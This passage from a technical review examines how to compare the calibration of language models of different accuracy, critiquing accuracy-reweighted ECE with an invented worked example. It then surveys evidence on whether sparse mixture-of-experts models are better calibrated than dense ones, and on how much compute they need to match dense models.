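Counting each right answer as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as 2 lowers a model's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones then count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. ECE uses these weights to calculate each bin's accuracy, average confidence and size. The method loses precision when a few wrong answers carry most of the weight. The effective sample size was about 90% of the original in a typical comparison, but only 14% in the worst case.

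In the candidate-aligned view, the experimenter pools the two models' answers to each question, and each model gives its confidence that each answer in the pool is correct. Because both models judge the same answers, the share of correct answers is the same for both. This view can also reveal whether a model favours its own answers. But judging pooled answers is a different task from rating its own answer, and the pool depends on the other model in the comparison.

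Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, shared outcomes as a check on it, and the candidate pool as a diagnostic.

### What happened to the advantage of larger models

Yang and colleagues compared three pairs of models that differ in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion. In five more pairs, the same model was tested with more and less reasoning. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA and FreshQA, which test factual knowledge, and from GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning. The datasets ranged from 198 to 2,841 questions. They measured stated confidence, P(True) and self-consistency, which here means the share of ten responses that agree with the first.

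Without correction, the difference in accuracy between two models correlated at −0.67 with the difference in their ECE (95% range −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. The arithmetic predicts this, but it would also happen if more accurate models really did express confidence better. Only 15 of the 40 points compare models of different sizes, and the same models appear in many points, so the range should probably be wider.

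The effect of equalising accuracy is more informative. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence on the two largest datasets, with the smaller model's figure first.

| Models and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Raw ECE | ECE after reweighting | ECE on shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 72B on TriviaQA | 41.4, 71.7 | 32.8, 20.6 | 32.8, 40.0 | 27.0, 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 72B on MMLU-Pro | 49.0, 71.6 | 44.8, 23.0 | 44.8, 43.6 | 28.3, 28.0 |
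| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B on TriviaQA | 59.9, 79.1 | 29.9, 18.9 | 29.9, 29.5 | 18.3, 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B on MMLU-Pro | 31.6, 57.6 | 57.3, 28.5 | 57.7, 40.2 | 49.4, 34.1 |

Reweighting reduced the larger Qwen2.5 model's ECE advantage on MMLU-Pro from 21.8 points to 1.2. If that model was overconfident in every bin, its raw and reweighted ECEs imply that its stated confidence averaged about 97% on right answers and only slightly less, about 88%, on wrong ones.

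Llama 3.1 differs in that the larger model kept its advantage in calibration error on MMLU-Pro, by more than 17 points after reweighting and 15 on questions where both models had the same outcome. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain its lower error on that benchmark. On TriviaQA, its advantage disappeared. Size seems to change how some models express confidence on some tasks, but we can't tell which models and tasks from a raw comparison.

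Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when the model with the lower raw error has the higher error after controlling for accuracy. Among pairs of models that differ in size, 0% to 53% of rankings reversed, depending on the kind of confidence, the error measure and the view. Each percentage comes from only 15 comparisons, so 53% means 8 reversals. One of the settings with a reported rate of 53% is the ECE of stated confidence after reweighting, but its detailed results show five reversals and two exact ties.

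Two of those five reversals involve gpt-oss, and those figures look unreliable. Reweighting should not change the ECE of the less accurate model, yet the 20-billion-parameter model's ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 7.9 to 19.0. The same 19.0 appears in the comparison of high and low reasoning effort, which suggests that the size comparison reuses a figure reweighted to a different accuracy. Three of the ten comparisons that don't involve gpt-oss reversed, all in favour of the smaller model.

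Many reversals are also small enough to be due to chance. Across all combinations of model pair, dataset, kind of confidence, view and error measure, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 stayed reversed in at least 95% of the resamples, so about one ranking in six was reliably reversed. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other, so raw ECE is safer for comparing models of similar accuracy.

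The pattern also appeared in tasks with partial credit. On 500 programming problems, scored by the share of tests each program passed, the larger Qwen2.5 model's ECE was 8.0 points lower than the smaller model's before reweighting and 8.5 points higher afterwards.

### A calibrated model that loses after reweighting

Reweighting removes the effect of accuracy, but it can also penalise a model for being calibrated. In an invented example, not taken from Yang and colleagues, a stronger model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while a weaker model always gives 0.7 and is right 60% of the time.

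| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Raw ECE | **0** | 0.1 |
| ECE with both reweighted to accuracy 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.1** |
| ECE with both reweighted to accuracy 0.8 | **0** | 0.1 |

The stronger model is perfectly calibrated and the weaker one is overconfident. Reweighting the stronger model's answers to an accuracy of 0.6 raises its calibration error to 0.2, which is higher than the weaker model's. The ranking by Brier score also reverses, with the stronger model at 0.28 and the weaker one at 0.25.

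The ranking depends on the target accuracy. Yang and colleagues reweight the stronger model down to the weaker model's accuracy, which favours whichever model states lower confidence if both are overconfident at that target. Reweighting the weaker model up to 0.8 instead would leave the stronger model ahead, and the ranking changes at a target of 0.75. The two models' answers don't justify choosing the lower accuracy as the target.

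Comparing the models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong can't reverse the ranking in this example, but it can hide the difference. Suppose the stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20, so each has an accuracy of 0.75 on those 80 questions. Both then have a calibration error of 0.05, although only one was miscalibrated on the full set.

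The cause is label shift, in which the proportions of the outcomes change but the cases within each outcome do not. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), reweighting data by class always produces label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that label shift damages calibration. Their example is a medical predictor trained in ordinary times and used in a pandemic. Each disease has the same symptoms as before, but the frequencies of the diseases have changed, so the old probabilities need correcting.

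A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right. Reweighting counts each correct answer 0.75 times and each mistake twice, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies those odds by 0.75/2, which gives 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.6. The stronger model would need a confidence of 0.6 to be calibrated on the reweighted answers, but it gave its confidence on the original questions, where 0.8 was correct.

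A related problem arises in forecasting, where selecting cases by their outcomes can make a deliberately biased forecast look better than an ideal one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 forecasts by an ideal forecaster and by an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the same forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

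Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. A forecast of average sales is always above zero, so every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Ordinary ECE avoids this problem by grouping cases by forecast and then looking at the outcomes.

The same reasoning applies to a language model's wrong answers, where any confidence above zero is too high in hindsight. Yang and colleagues suggest that higher confidence on questions both models got wrong may reveal more severe overconfidence. That is possible, but a calibrated model that always states 0.8 confidence is also 0.8 confident in its wrong answers. The candidate pool avoids this problem because its answers are selected by who wrote them, regardless of whether they are right.

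Reweighting is still useful for predicting a model's ECE on harder questions. The prediction holds if, as Yang and colleagues assume, the model's confidence on right answers, and on wrong ones, stays the same when its accuracy changes. This seems roughly true of some small models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose ECE in Shen's tests rose almost as much as its accuracy fell on the harder questions. A model that lowers its confidence on harder questions would have a lower ECE than predicted, and the only way to find out whether it does is to test it on such questions.

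### Relying on confidence and noticing mistakes

Raw ECE is the better measure of whether people can take a model's confidence at face value. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that probabilities are calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on them could do better by consistently replacing one action with another. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the loss from trusting the probabilities is at most twice the ECE.

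Suppose a reader gains 0.35 from accepting a right answer, loses 0.65 from accepting a wrong one, and gains nothing by checking. Accepting is worthwhile when the probability of a right answer is above 0.65, so a reader who trusts either model in the invented example will accept all its answers. The reader gains an average of 0.15 per answer with the stronger model but loses 0.05 with the weaker one, and would do better to check all of the weaker model's answers. Raw ECE, unlike the reweighted ECE, ranks the two models correctly for this reader. Higher accuracy at the same stated confidence makes an overconfident model safer to trust, so for this purpose the effect of accuracy on ECE is not a distortion. The ranking applies only to questions like those in the test.

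Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Both models in the invented example have no discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.5, because each gives all its answers the same confidence. The weaker model therefore scores better after reweighting because its confidence is lower, not because it discriminates better. Reweighting has no effect on AUROC, because it gives all right answers one weight and all wrong answers another, and AUROC compares a random right answer with a random wrong one. ACE's reweighted ECE is useful for checking whether two models differ in how confident they are when right and when wrong, but it mixes discrimination with the general level of confidence.

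A classifier can have a very low ECE even if its confidences don't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge replaced all of an image classifier's confidences with the classifier's average accuracy on separate data. ECE fell from 9.4 points to 0.2, compared with 2.6 for temperature scaling. The classifier's accuracy did not change, but its log loss more than doubled. They recommend always reporting a proper score beside ECE.

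Psychologists have long tried to separate people's ability to notice their mistakes from their ability at the task and their general level of confidence. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe the standard measure, which divides sensitivity to one's own errors by sensitivity on the task itself. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, this ratio is not well defined for open questions, because it requires a task with two alternatives. Cacioli instead divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

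$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about which answers are right, and it would be 1 if confidence identified them perfectly. Cacioli applied the measure to the average token log-probabilities of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2 was the most accurate, at 63%, but its confidence was the least informative, at 0.15. The base version of Llama 3 was the least accurate, at 48%, and its confidence was the most informative, at 0.30. On a second set of questions, the two rankings were uncorrelated. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a more accurate model can have less informative confidence.

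Scoring errors can distort all these measures. In earlier versions of the study, an automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's right answers, mostly because the model wrote them inside longer sentences. Correcting the scores raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from most informative of the four to third most informative. A study of model size faces the same risk if larger and smaller models phrase their answers differently.

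Among the dense Qwen3 models without extended reasoning, the largest model's stated confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than any smaller model's did. But its confidence was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

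## Whether sparse models are better calibrated than dense ones

The few direct comparisons do not show that sparse models are generally better or worse calibrated than dense ones. In language models, the result depends on the kind of confidence measured, and much of the difference comes from differences in accuracy. In image classifiers, the dense models had lower ECE. The question now affects the leading open models. Li and Wicker observed in *Variational Routing* (2026) that every open model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, was a mixture of experts.

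### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which lets a token use information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with several such networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. Let $E_1,\dots,E_N$ be the layer's $N$ experts, and let $u$ be the list of numbers that represents the current token.

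1. The router multiplies $u$ by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ that sum to 1.
3. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. The others do nothing for this token.
4. Each chosen expert processes $u$, and the layer adds up the outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities:

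$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i\,E_i(u).$$

If four experts have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and $k$ is 2, the layer runs only the first two and returns $0.50\,E_1(u)+0.30\,E_2(u)$. Some models rescale the two weights to sum to 1, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375. The router selects experts separately for each token in each such layer. One of IBM's Granite models has 40 experts in each of its 32 layers and uses 8 of them for each token, so about 0.8 billion of its 3.3 billion parameters are active at a time.

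The output $y$ is another list of numbers, which later blocks process further. The model computes next-token probabilities only after the last block, so an expert inside a language model has no confidence of its own to check for calibration.

"Sparse" can also describe a pruned model, in which developers have permanently set some weights to zero. A pruned model uses its remaining weights for every token, whereas a mixture of experts keeps all its weights and uses different ones for different tokens. Pruning removes part of what a network has learned, so its effect on calibration is a poor guide to the effect of routing.

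### Reasons to expect a difference

Dense and sparse models are trained to minimise the same log loss, so the argument that pretraining produces calibration applies to both. A large difference in calibration between dense and sparse base models would therefore be surprising.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why sparse and dense models might differ in calibration. Tao and colleagues suggest that using different parameters for different inputs allows more specialised behaviour and more nuanced estimates of uncertainty, but they did not test this explanation. A sparse layer also resembles an ensemble, because it combines the outputs of several networks, and ensembles are often well calibrated. However, an experiment on image classifiers found little support for this idea. Li and Wicker expect routing to harm calibration, because always picking the top $k$ experts discards the router's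 uncertainty about which experts to use. They tested this by changing the router, but only in sparse models.

### One sparse and one dense Qwen3 model

The most direct comparison of post-trained language models is between the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-32B, two of the 80 models that Tao and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro. They have similar total parameter counts. The ECE figures are in percentage points.

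| Measure | Sparse, no thinking | Dense, no thinking | Sparse, thinking | Dense, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 69.7 | 86.1 | 84.1 |
| ECE, hedging | 24.3 | **21.8** | **5.2** | 9.2 |
| ECE, stated | 26.4 | **22.8** | **6.8** | 9.9 |
| ECE, token probability | 26.9 | **14.9** | 8.0 | **4.2** |
| AUROC, hedging | **0.748** | 0.705 | **0.788** | 0.726 |
| AUROC, stated | **0.733** | 0.689 | **0.794** | 0.733 |
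| AUROC, token probability | **0.733** | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

Tao and colleagues report that when they judged confidence from hedging language, the sparse model was better calibrated than the dense one in both thinking and non-thinking modes. Their detailed results support this only for thinking mode. Without thinking, the dense model's ECE was 2.5 points lower.

In each mode, the more accurate model had the lower ECE for both hedging and stated confidence. In the mode without thinking, the sum of accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence is 92.6 for the sparse model and 92.5 for the dense one. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, these sums are their average stated confidences. In that case, the two models stated almost the same confidence on average, and the dense model had a lower ECE only because it answered more questions correctly.

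With thinking enabled, the sparse model was 2.0 points more accurate than the dense one, and its ECE was 3.1 points lower for stated confidence and 4.0 points lower for hedging. The difference in accuracy would account for about two thirds of the first ECE gap and half of the second. The remaining one or two points could mean that the sparse model was slightly less overconfident. They could also arise because Tao and colleagues dropped unreadable responses, which may have been to different questions for each model.

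The largest difference favours the dense 32-billion-parameter model. When the models answered without thinking, the ECE of its token probabilities was 12 points lower than the sparse model's, although the dense model was only 3.5 points more accurate. Density is an unlikely reason for the gap, because the sparse model resembles most of the dense Qwen3 models and the 32-billion-parameter model does not. For token probabilities, accuracy plus ECE is 93.1 for the sparse model, between 92 and 95 for the dense models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and 84.6 for the dense model with 32 billion.

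Post-training may be part of the reason. Tao and colleagues describe the two models' training as closely matched. But according to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the dense model went through all of the company's post-training stages, while the sparse one learned mainly from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models.

Comparing base models avoids this problem. The sparse base model answered 60.4% of the questions correctly, and the dense 14-billion-parameter base model answered 59.3%. The sparse model's ECE was lower by 1.1 points for stated confidence, 1.7 for token probabilities and 1.5 for hedging. Its higher accuracy alone would account for most of that difference, so the two models were about equally overconfident.

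The evidence for the sparse post-trained model is stronger on discrimination. Its AUROC was higher in five of the six comparisons in the table and equal in the sixth, and higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC. But when Tao and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, the dense model had higher AUROC (0.817 against 0.789) and lower ECE (8.2 points against 15.5). They say there are too few comparable pairs to tell whether sparse models have a general advantage, and call for more comparisons.

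### Next-token calibration in base models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the base version of the same sparse model on predicting the next token in recent web text. Its ECE was 0.743 points, within the range of 0.626 to 0.912 for the five dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. This comparison is cleaner than the one on MMLU-Pro because all six models come from one family, none had been post-trained, and all were tested on the same documents without a prompt that might suit one better than another.

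The test would probably have missed a true gap of one or two tenths of a point between sparse and dense models, because resampling the documents gave a 95% range about half a point wide for the change between the smallest and largest dense Qwen3 models. The test also included no dense Qwen3 model with as many total parameters as the sparse one.

The sparse model looks slightly less well calibrated when calibration is measured by how much correcting the models' probabilities reduces their log loss. These reductions are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

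| Correction | Sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B | Five dense Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Top token only | 0.031 | 0.015 to 0.057 |
| Separate adjustment for each token | 0.192 | 0.094 to 0.169 |
| Neural network | 0.180 | 0.068 to 0.143 |

The two corrections that can change the whole distribution reduced log loss more on the sparse model than on any dense model. This could mean that the sparse model's probabilities for less likely tokens are slightly worse calibrated, which ECE would miss because it covers only the top token. The evidence is weak, because the 95% range for the neural network's reduction on the sparse model, 0.098 to 0.257, overlaps the range for every dense model. The reduction is also only about 0.03% of the sparse model's log loss, so any such difference has almost no practical effect on next-token prediction.

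### Image classifiers and the ensemble explanation

When an ensemble averages its models' predictions, disagreement lowers confidence. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, the average is 0.75. In *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) examined whether combining experts inside a sparse model has a similar effect.

The researchers used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The sparse versions had mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts each, placed near the end of the network. The researchers pretrained all the models on 300 million images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. The table gives averages over eight training runs for models of one size.

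| Model | Error rate (%) | Log loss | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 18.65 | 0.688 | 2.2 |
| Sparse, 2 experts per patch | 16.76 | 0.638 | 3.3 |
| Sparse, 4 experts per patch | 16.70 | 0.636 | 3.4 |
| Sparse, 8 experts per patch | 16.72 | 0.635 | 2.8 |
| Two separate groups of experts, predictions averaged | 16.49 | 0.612 | **1.3** |

The sparse model with two experts per patch was more accurate than the dense one and had a lower log loss, but its ECE was 1.1 points higher. The standard errors of the ECE figures are about 0.1 points or less, so variation between training runs does not explain the gap. The difference in accuracy does not explain it either. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, higher accuracy alone would have lowered the sparse model's ECE, so its average confidence must have been about 3 points higher than the dense model's. Allingham and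 colleagues found that dense models had consistently lower ECE across the sizes they tested, though ECE did not steadily rise or fall as the models grew.

These figures are for models without temperature scaling, and applying it might remove much of the difference. Fine-tuning may have contributed to the difference, because image classifiers that see the same pictures repeatedly tend to become overconfident, and a sparse model with more parameters could fit those pictures more closely. The result therefore may not apply to language models after pretraining.

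Sparse models were better at detecting images from a different dataset than the one used for fine-tuning, outperforming dense models at every size but one. Allingham and colleagues suggest that dense models are better at judging how large their uncertainty is, while sparse models are better at ranking inputs by uncertainty. The Qwen3 pair shows a similar pattern, with higher AUROC for the sparse model but no consistent advantage in ECE. However, this is only one pair, and detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

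To get the benefit of an ensemble, Allingham and colleagues divided the 32 experts into two groups of 16, each with its own router. They passed each image's patches through both groups, using two experts from each, and averaged the two final predictions. This model, in the last row of the table, had an ECE of 1.3 points, compared with 3.4 for an ordinary sparse model that also used four experts per patch.

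Neither half of this change was enough alone. With two groups of experts but only one prediction, ECE stayed at 3.4 points. With two predictions from one shared set of experts, it fell only to 2.8 because the predictions were almost identical. As the number of experts shared between the two groups rose from 0 to 8 to 16, the predictions became more alike and ECE rose from 1.3 to 2.1 to 3.0 points.

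These results are evidence against the ensemble explanation, at least for images. An ordinary sparse layer combines its experts before the model makes a prediction, so later layers can still produce a very confident answer when the experts disagree. When predictions are averaged, disagreement lowers the final confidence. Allingham and colleagues also found that ensembling several separate models helped sparse and dense models about equally. If each sparse model already worked like an ensemble, it would probably gain less.

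### Changing the router

Li and Wicker observe that small changes to the input can change which experts a router picks. They added random noise to a sparse model's internal representation of each token and compared the experts it chose with and without the noise. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which uses four routed experts per token, noise at 1% of the representation's average size reduced the overlap between the two sets of experts to 0.53, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no experts in common.

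To fix this, they treat the router's scores as uncertain. In ten layers, they add a small network beside the router. For each token, it predicts how far the scores should shift and how much they could vary, including which experts' scores tend to rise and fall together. When answering a question, the model draws 35 sets of scores, converts each set to probabilities and averages them. It then picks the top $k$ experts as usual, so the number of active experts does not change.

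The table gives the results for OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. Each cell shows the ordinary router's figure first, then the modified router's.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 74.6 → 74.0 | 25.2 → 1.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 80.4 → 80.2 | 12.7 → 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 80.2 → 80.0 | 16.8 → 5.4 |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, and accuracy fell very little. With 500 test questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were all near 0.75 would still have an ECE of about 1.5 points, so the two lowest results are about as good as the test can measure.

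Li and Wicker take the high ECE of the ordinary routers as confirmation that such routers tend to be overconfident, but fine-tuning is at least as plausible a cause. Before measuring the ordinary routers, they fine-tuned each model for three passes over OpenBookQA's 5,000 training questions. Granite's ECE of 25.2 points is almost equal to its error rate of 25.4%, which is what we would expect from a model that gives nearly 100% confidence to every answer. Dense models can also become overconfident after repeated training on a small dataset. The experiment does not show whether a dense model would have done any better, because all three models it tested are sparse.

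Another of the high figures is too large for overconfidence alone to explain. On ARC-Challenge, Granite with its ordinary router had an ECE of 20.1 points but an error rate of 11.8%. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, so either Granite was underconfident on many of these answers or the figure is wrong.

The experiment shows that routing can affect calibration, because Li and Wicker kept the rest of the model fixed while they trained the added networks. It does not show that the original router caused the poor calibration, since a correction such as temperature scaling can also improve calibration without identifying the cause. The added networks had up to ten further passes through the training questions, with early stopping based on log loss on separate questions, while the ordinary router had no second stage of training. The main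 comparisons include a temperature applied to the router's probabilities, which reduced Granite's ECE to 10.7 points, but not the standard correction applied to the answer probabilities.

In a smaller experiment, Li and Wicker avoided the effects of fine-tuning by using Granite without any training on the task. In one layer at a time, they made the router sample experts at random, in proportion to sharpened probabilities, instead of always choosing the top eight. This usually lowered ECE while preserving accuracy in middle and later layers, but it made the model much less accurate when applied to either of the first two. The result is better evidence that fixed routing contributes to overconfidence, but random variation inside a dense network can also make its predictions less extreme, so the benefit may not be specific to sparse models.

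### When calibrated experts make a calibrated whole

In some mixtures of experts, unlike those in language models, each expert predicts the answer itself. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, asked whether such a mixture is calibrated if every expert is calibrated on the cases it receives. They found that it depends on how the router combines the experts' predictions.

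With hard routing, each case goes to a single expert, whose prediction becomes the mixture's prediction. If 70% of the cases to which each expert assigns a probability of 0.7 turn out positive, the same is true of the mixture. This holds even if the mix of cases changes. For example, a model with calibrated history and mathematics experts stays calibrated when the share of mathematics questions rises, as long as each expert stays calibrated on its own subject.

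With soft routing, the mixture averages the experts' predictions, so it can be miscalibrated even if every expert is calibrated. In an invented example, two experts always have equal weight, and there are four equally common kinds of case.

| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Mixture's prediction | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
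| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both experts are perfectly calibrated. For instance, when Expert 1 predicts 0.9, the event happens in 100% of one kind of case and 80% of another, which averages 90%. But the mixture predicts the wrong frequency in every row, and its ECE is 15 points. Its average prediction still matches the overall frequency of 70%, which is the most that calibrated experts guarantee under soft routing.

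A soft mixture that is calibrated on its training data may not stay calibrated when the mix of cases changes. It can predict 0.7 for two kinds of case when the event happens in 80% of the first kind and 60% of the second. The errors cancel if the two kinds are equally common, but if the first becomes three times as common as the second, the event happens 75% of the time and the mixture is underconfident by 5 percentage points. Wong and colleagues proved that a soft mixture stays calibrated under every such change only if its prediction is right, on average, for each combination of routing weights and expert predictions.

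They also compared a soft mixture of four experts with a single classifier built on the same network. The two had almost the same ECE on ordinary images (5.5 points for the mixture and 5.4 for the single classifier) and on online comments (7.1 and 6.9). When both were trained on other styles of picture and tested on sketches, the mixture's ECE was 3.4 points lower, but its accuracy was also 3 points higher. Calibrating each expert separately lowered the mixture's ECE by only about half a point on the ordinary images and the comments.

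A training method that gives more weight to examples with high loss had a much larger effect. On images that people found hard to classify, it reduced the mixture's ECE from 28.1 to 7.4 points, while accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.2%. The main comparisons do not include a single classifier trained the same way, so routing may explain little of the gain.

The routers in a model such as Qwen3 make a hard choice of which experts to run and then mix the experts' outputs, which are not predictions. Neither the guarantee for hard routing nor the warning about soft routing therefore applies directly to such a model. Wong and colleagues expect the problem with soft mixtures to persist in large sparse models, and possibly to worsen, because more experts create more combinations whose frequencies can change. They have not tested this, and their experiments used only four experts.

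## How much compute a sparse model needs to match a dense model's calibration

Even if sparse models are no better calibrated than dense ones, they may reach the same calibration more cheaply, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. To measure the saving, choose a value of ECE, find the cheapest dense model and the cheapest sparse model that reach it, and divide their compute:

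$$R=\frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{sparse}}}.$$

If $R$ is 4, the sparse model needs a quarter of the dense model's compute. The comparison has to use the dense model that reaches the same ECE with the least compute. If dense models with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters have the same ECE, comparing a sparse model with the larger one would overstate the saving from sparsity, because the smaller dense model also uses less compute than the larger one.

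Published figures for one sparse Qwen3 model imply values of $R$ from about 1 to 6, depending on the kind of confidence, and sometimes imply no definite value. $R$ is hard to estimate mainly because ECE falls slowly, or not at all, as dense models grow.

### Operations, speed and memory

For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as many, because it also has to work out how to change each parameter. With $N_a$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens,

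$$C_{\text{inference}}\approx 2N_a\ \text{per token},\qquad C_{\text{training}}\approx 6N_aD.$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters and needs about 6 billion operations per token, while the dense Qwen3-32B needs about 64 billion. Memory depends on total rather than active parameters, so both models take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Reducing the number of operations doesn't reduce training time by the same proportion. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a sparse one with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters, using otherwise identical settings. The sparse model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third as many tokens, and so with about a third of the operations. But each processor handled 23,600 tokens per second for the sparse model, compared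 with 37,500 for the dense one, so the sparse model reached that performance only about twice as fast.

The best model can depend on whether compute is measured in operations or time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that for a fixed number of operations, the sparsest model they considered always had the lowest predicted loss. When they instead fixed the budget at four server nodes for five days, a less sparse model did better by 0.031 nats because the hardware ran it more efficiently. A value of $R$ therefore needs a label showing whether it is based on inference operations, training operations or processor time.

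### Ratios for loss and accuracy

Researchers have measured the same kind of ratio for log loss and accuracy since at least 2021. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) compared dense models of up to 13 billion parameters with sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion, all trained on 300 billion tokens. No two models performed exactly alike, so the researchers estimated the compute a dense model would need to match a sparse one by interpolating between the two nearest dense models on a logarithmic scale.

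Their results on six tasks show how this works. A sparse model that took 1.30 zettaFLOPs to train (a zettaFLOP is $10^{21}$ operations) had an average accuracy of 68.2%. The nearest dense models had 66.8% after 3.57 zettaFLOPs and 69.6% after 7.08. The sparse model's accuracy is halfway between them, which corresponds to

$$3.57\times\left(\frac{7.08}{3.57}\right)^{0.5}\approx 5.0\ \text{zettaFLOPs},$$

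so the ratio is about 3.9. The same calculation for a larger sparse model, which took 4.53 zettaFLOPs, gives about 2.3. Artetxe and colleagues likewise report that the advantage shrinks with scale.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found the opposite, that the ratio grew with the compute budget. It also grew as a smaller share of the experts was active. To test their formula, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower final training loss with less than a seventh of the compute. Different training settings may explain the disagreement about scale. Tian and colleagues derived separate learning rates and batch sizes for dense and sparse models, whereas Artetxe and colleagues used the same settings for both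 and acknowledged that these may not have suited the sparse ones.

Most of these comparisons allow the sparse model far more total parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Xuyang Li and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse and dense models with about 2 billion total parameters each. With 20% of its parameters active, the sparse model had a loss 0.0064 bits per character lower than a dense model trained with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than one trained with 1.8 times as much. By interpolation, a dense model would need only about 1.4 times the sparse model's compute to match its loss. The sparse model also needed 4.6 times as much training text.

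| Study | What the two models match on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues | Loss on text like the training data | 8 to 16 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | Loss on other text | 2 to 4 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | Accuracy without examples | about 4, falling with scale |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Loss and accuracy | about 3 |
| Tian and colleagues | Training loss | over 7 |
| Li and colleagues | Validation loss, with equal total parameters | about 1.4 |

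### Why the ratio for calibration may differ

Even very small base models, which have high log loss, have low next-token ECE, so loss and ECE are not closely related. The compute ratios at which sparse models match dense models' loss therefore may not apply to calibration. They would apply if ECE depended only on loss, and in the same way for dense and sparse models.

Accuracy doesn't always follow loss. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared models with different shares of inactive experts. At the same pretraining loss, the sparser models did about as well as the others on world knowledge and common-sense reasoning but worse on reading comprehension. A sparse model would therefore need more compute to match a dense model's reading comprehension than to match its loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token for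 such tasks, which might also affect how well they judge their own answers.

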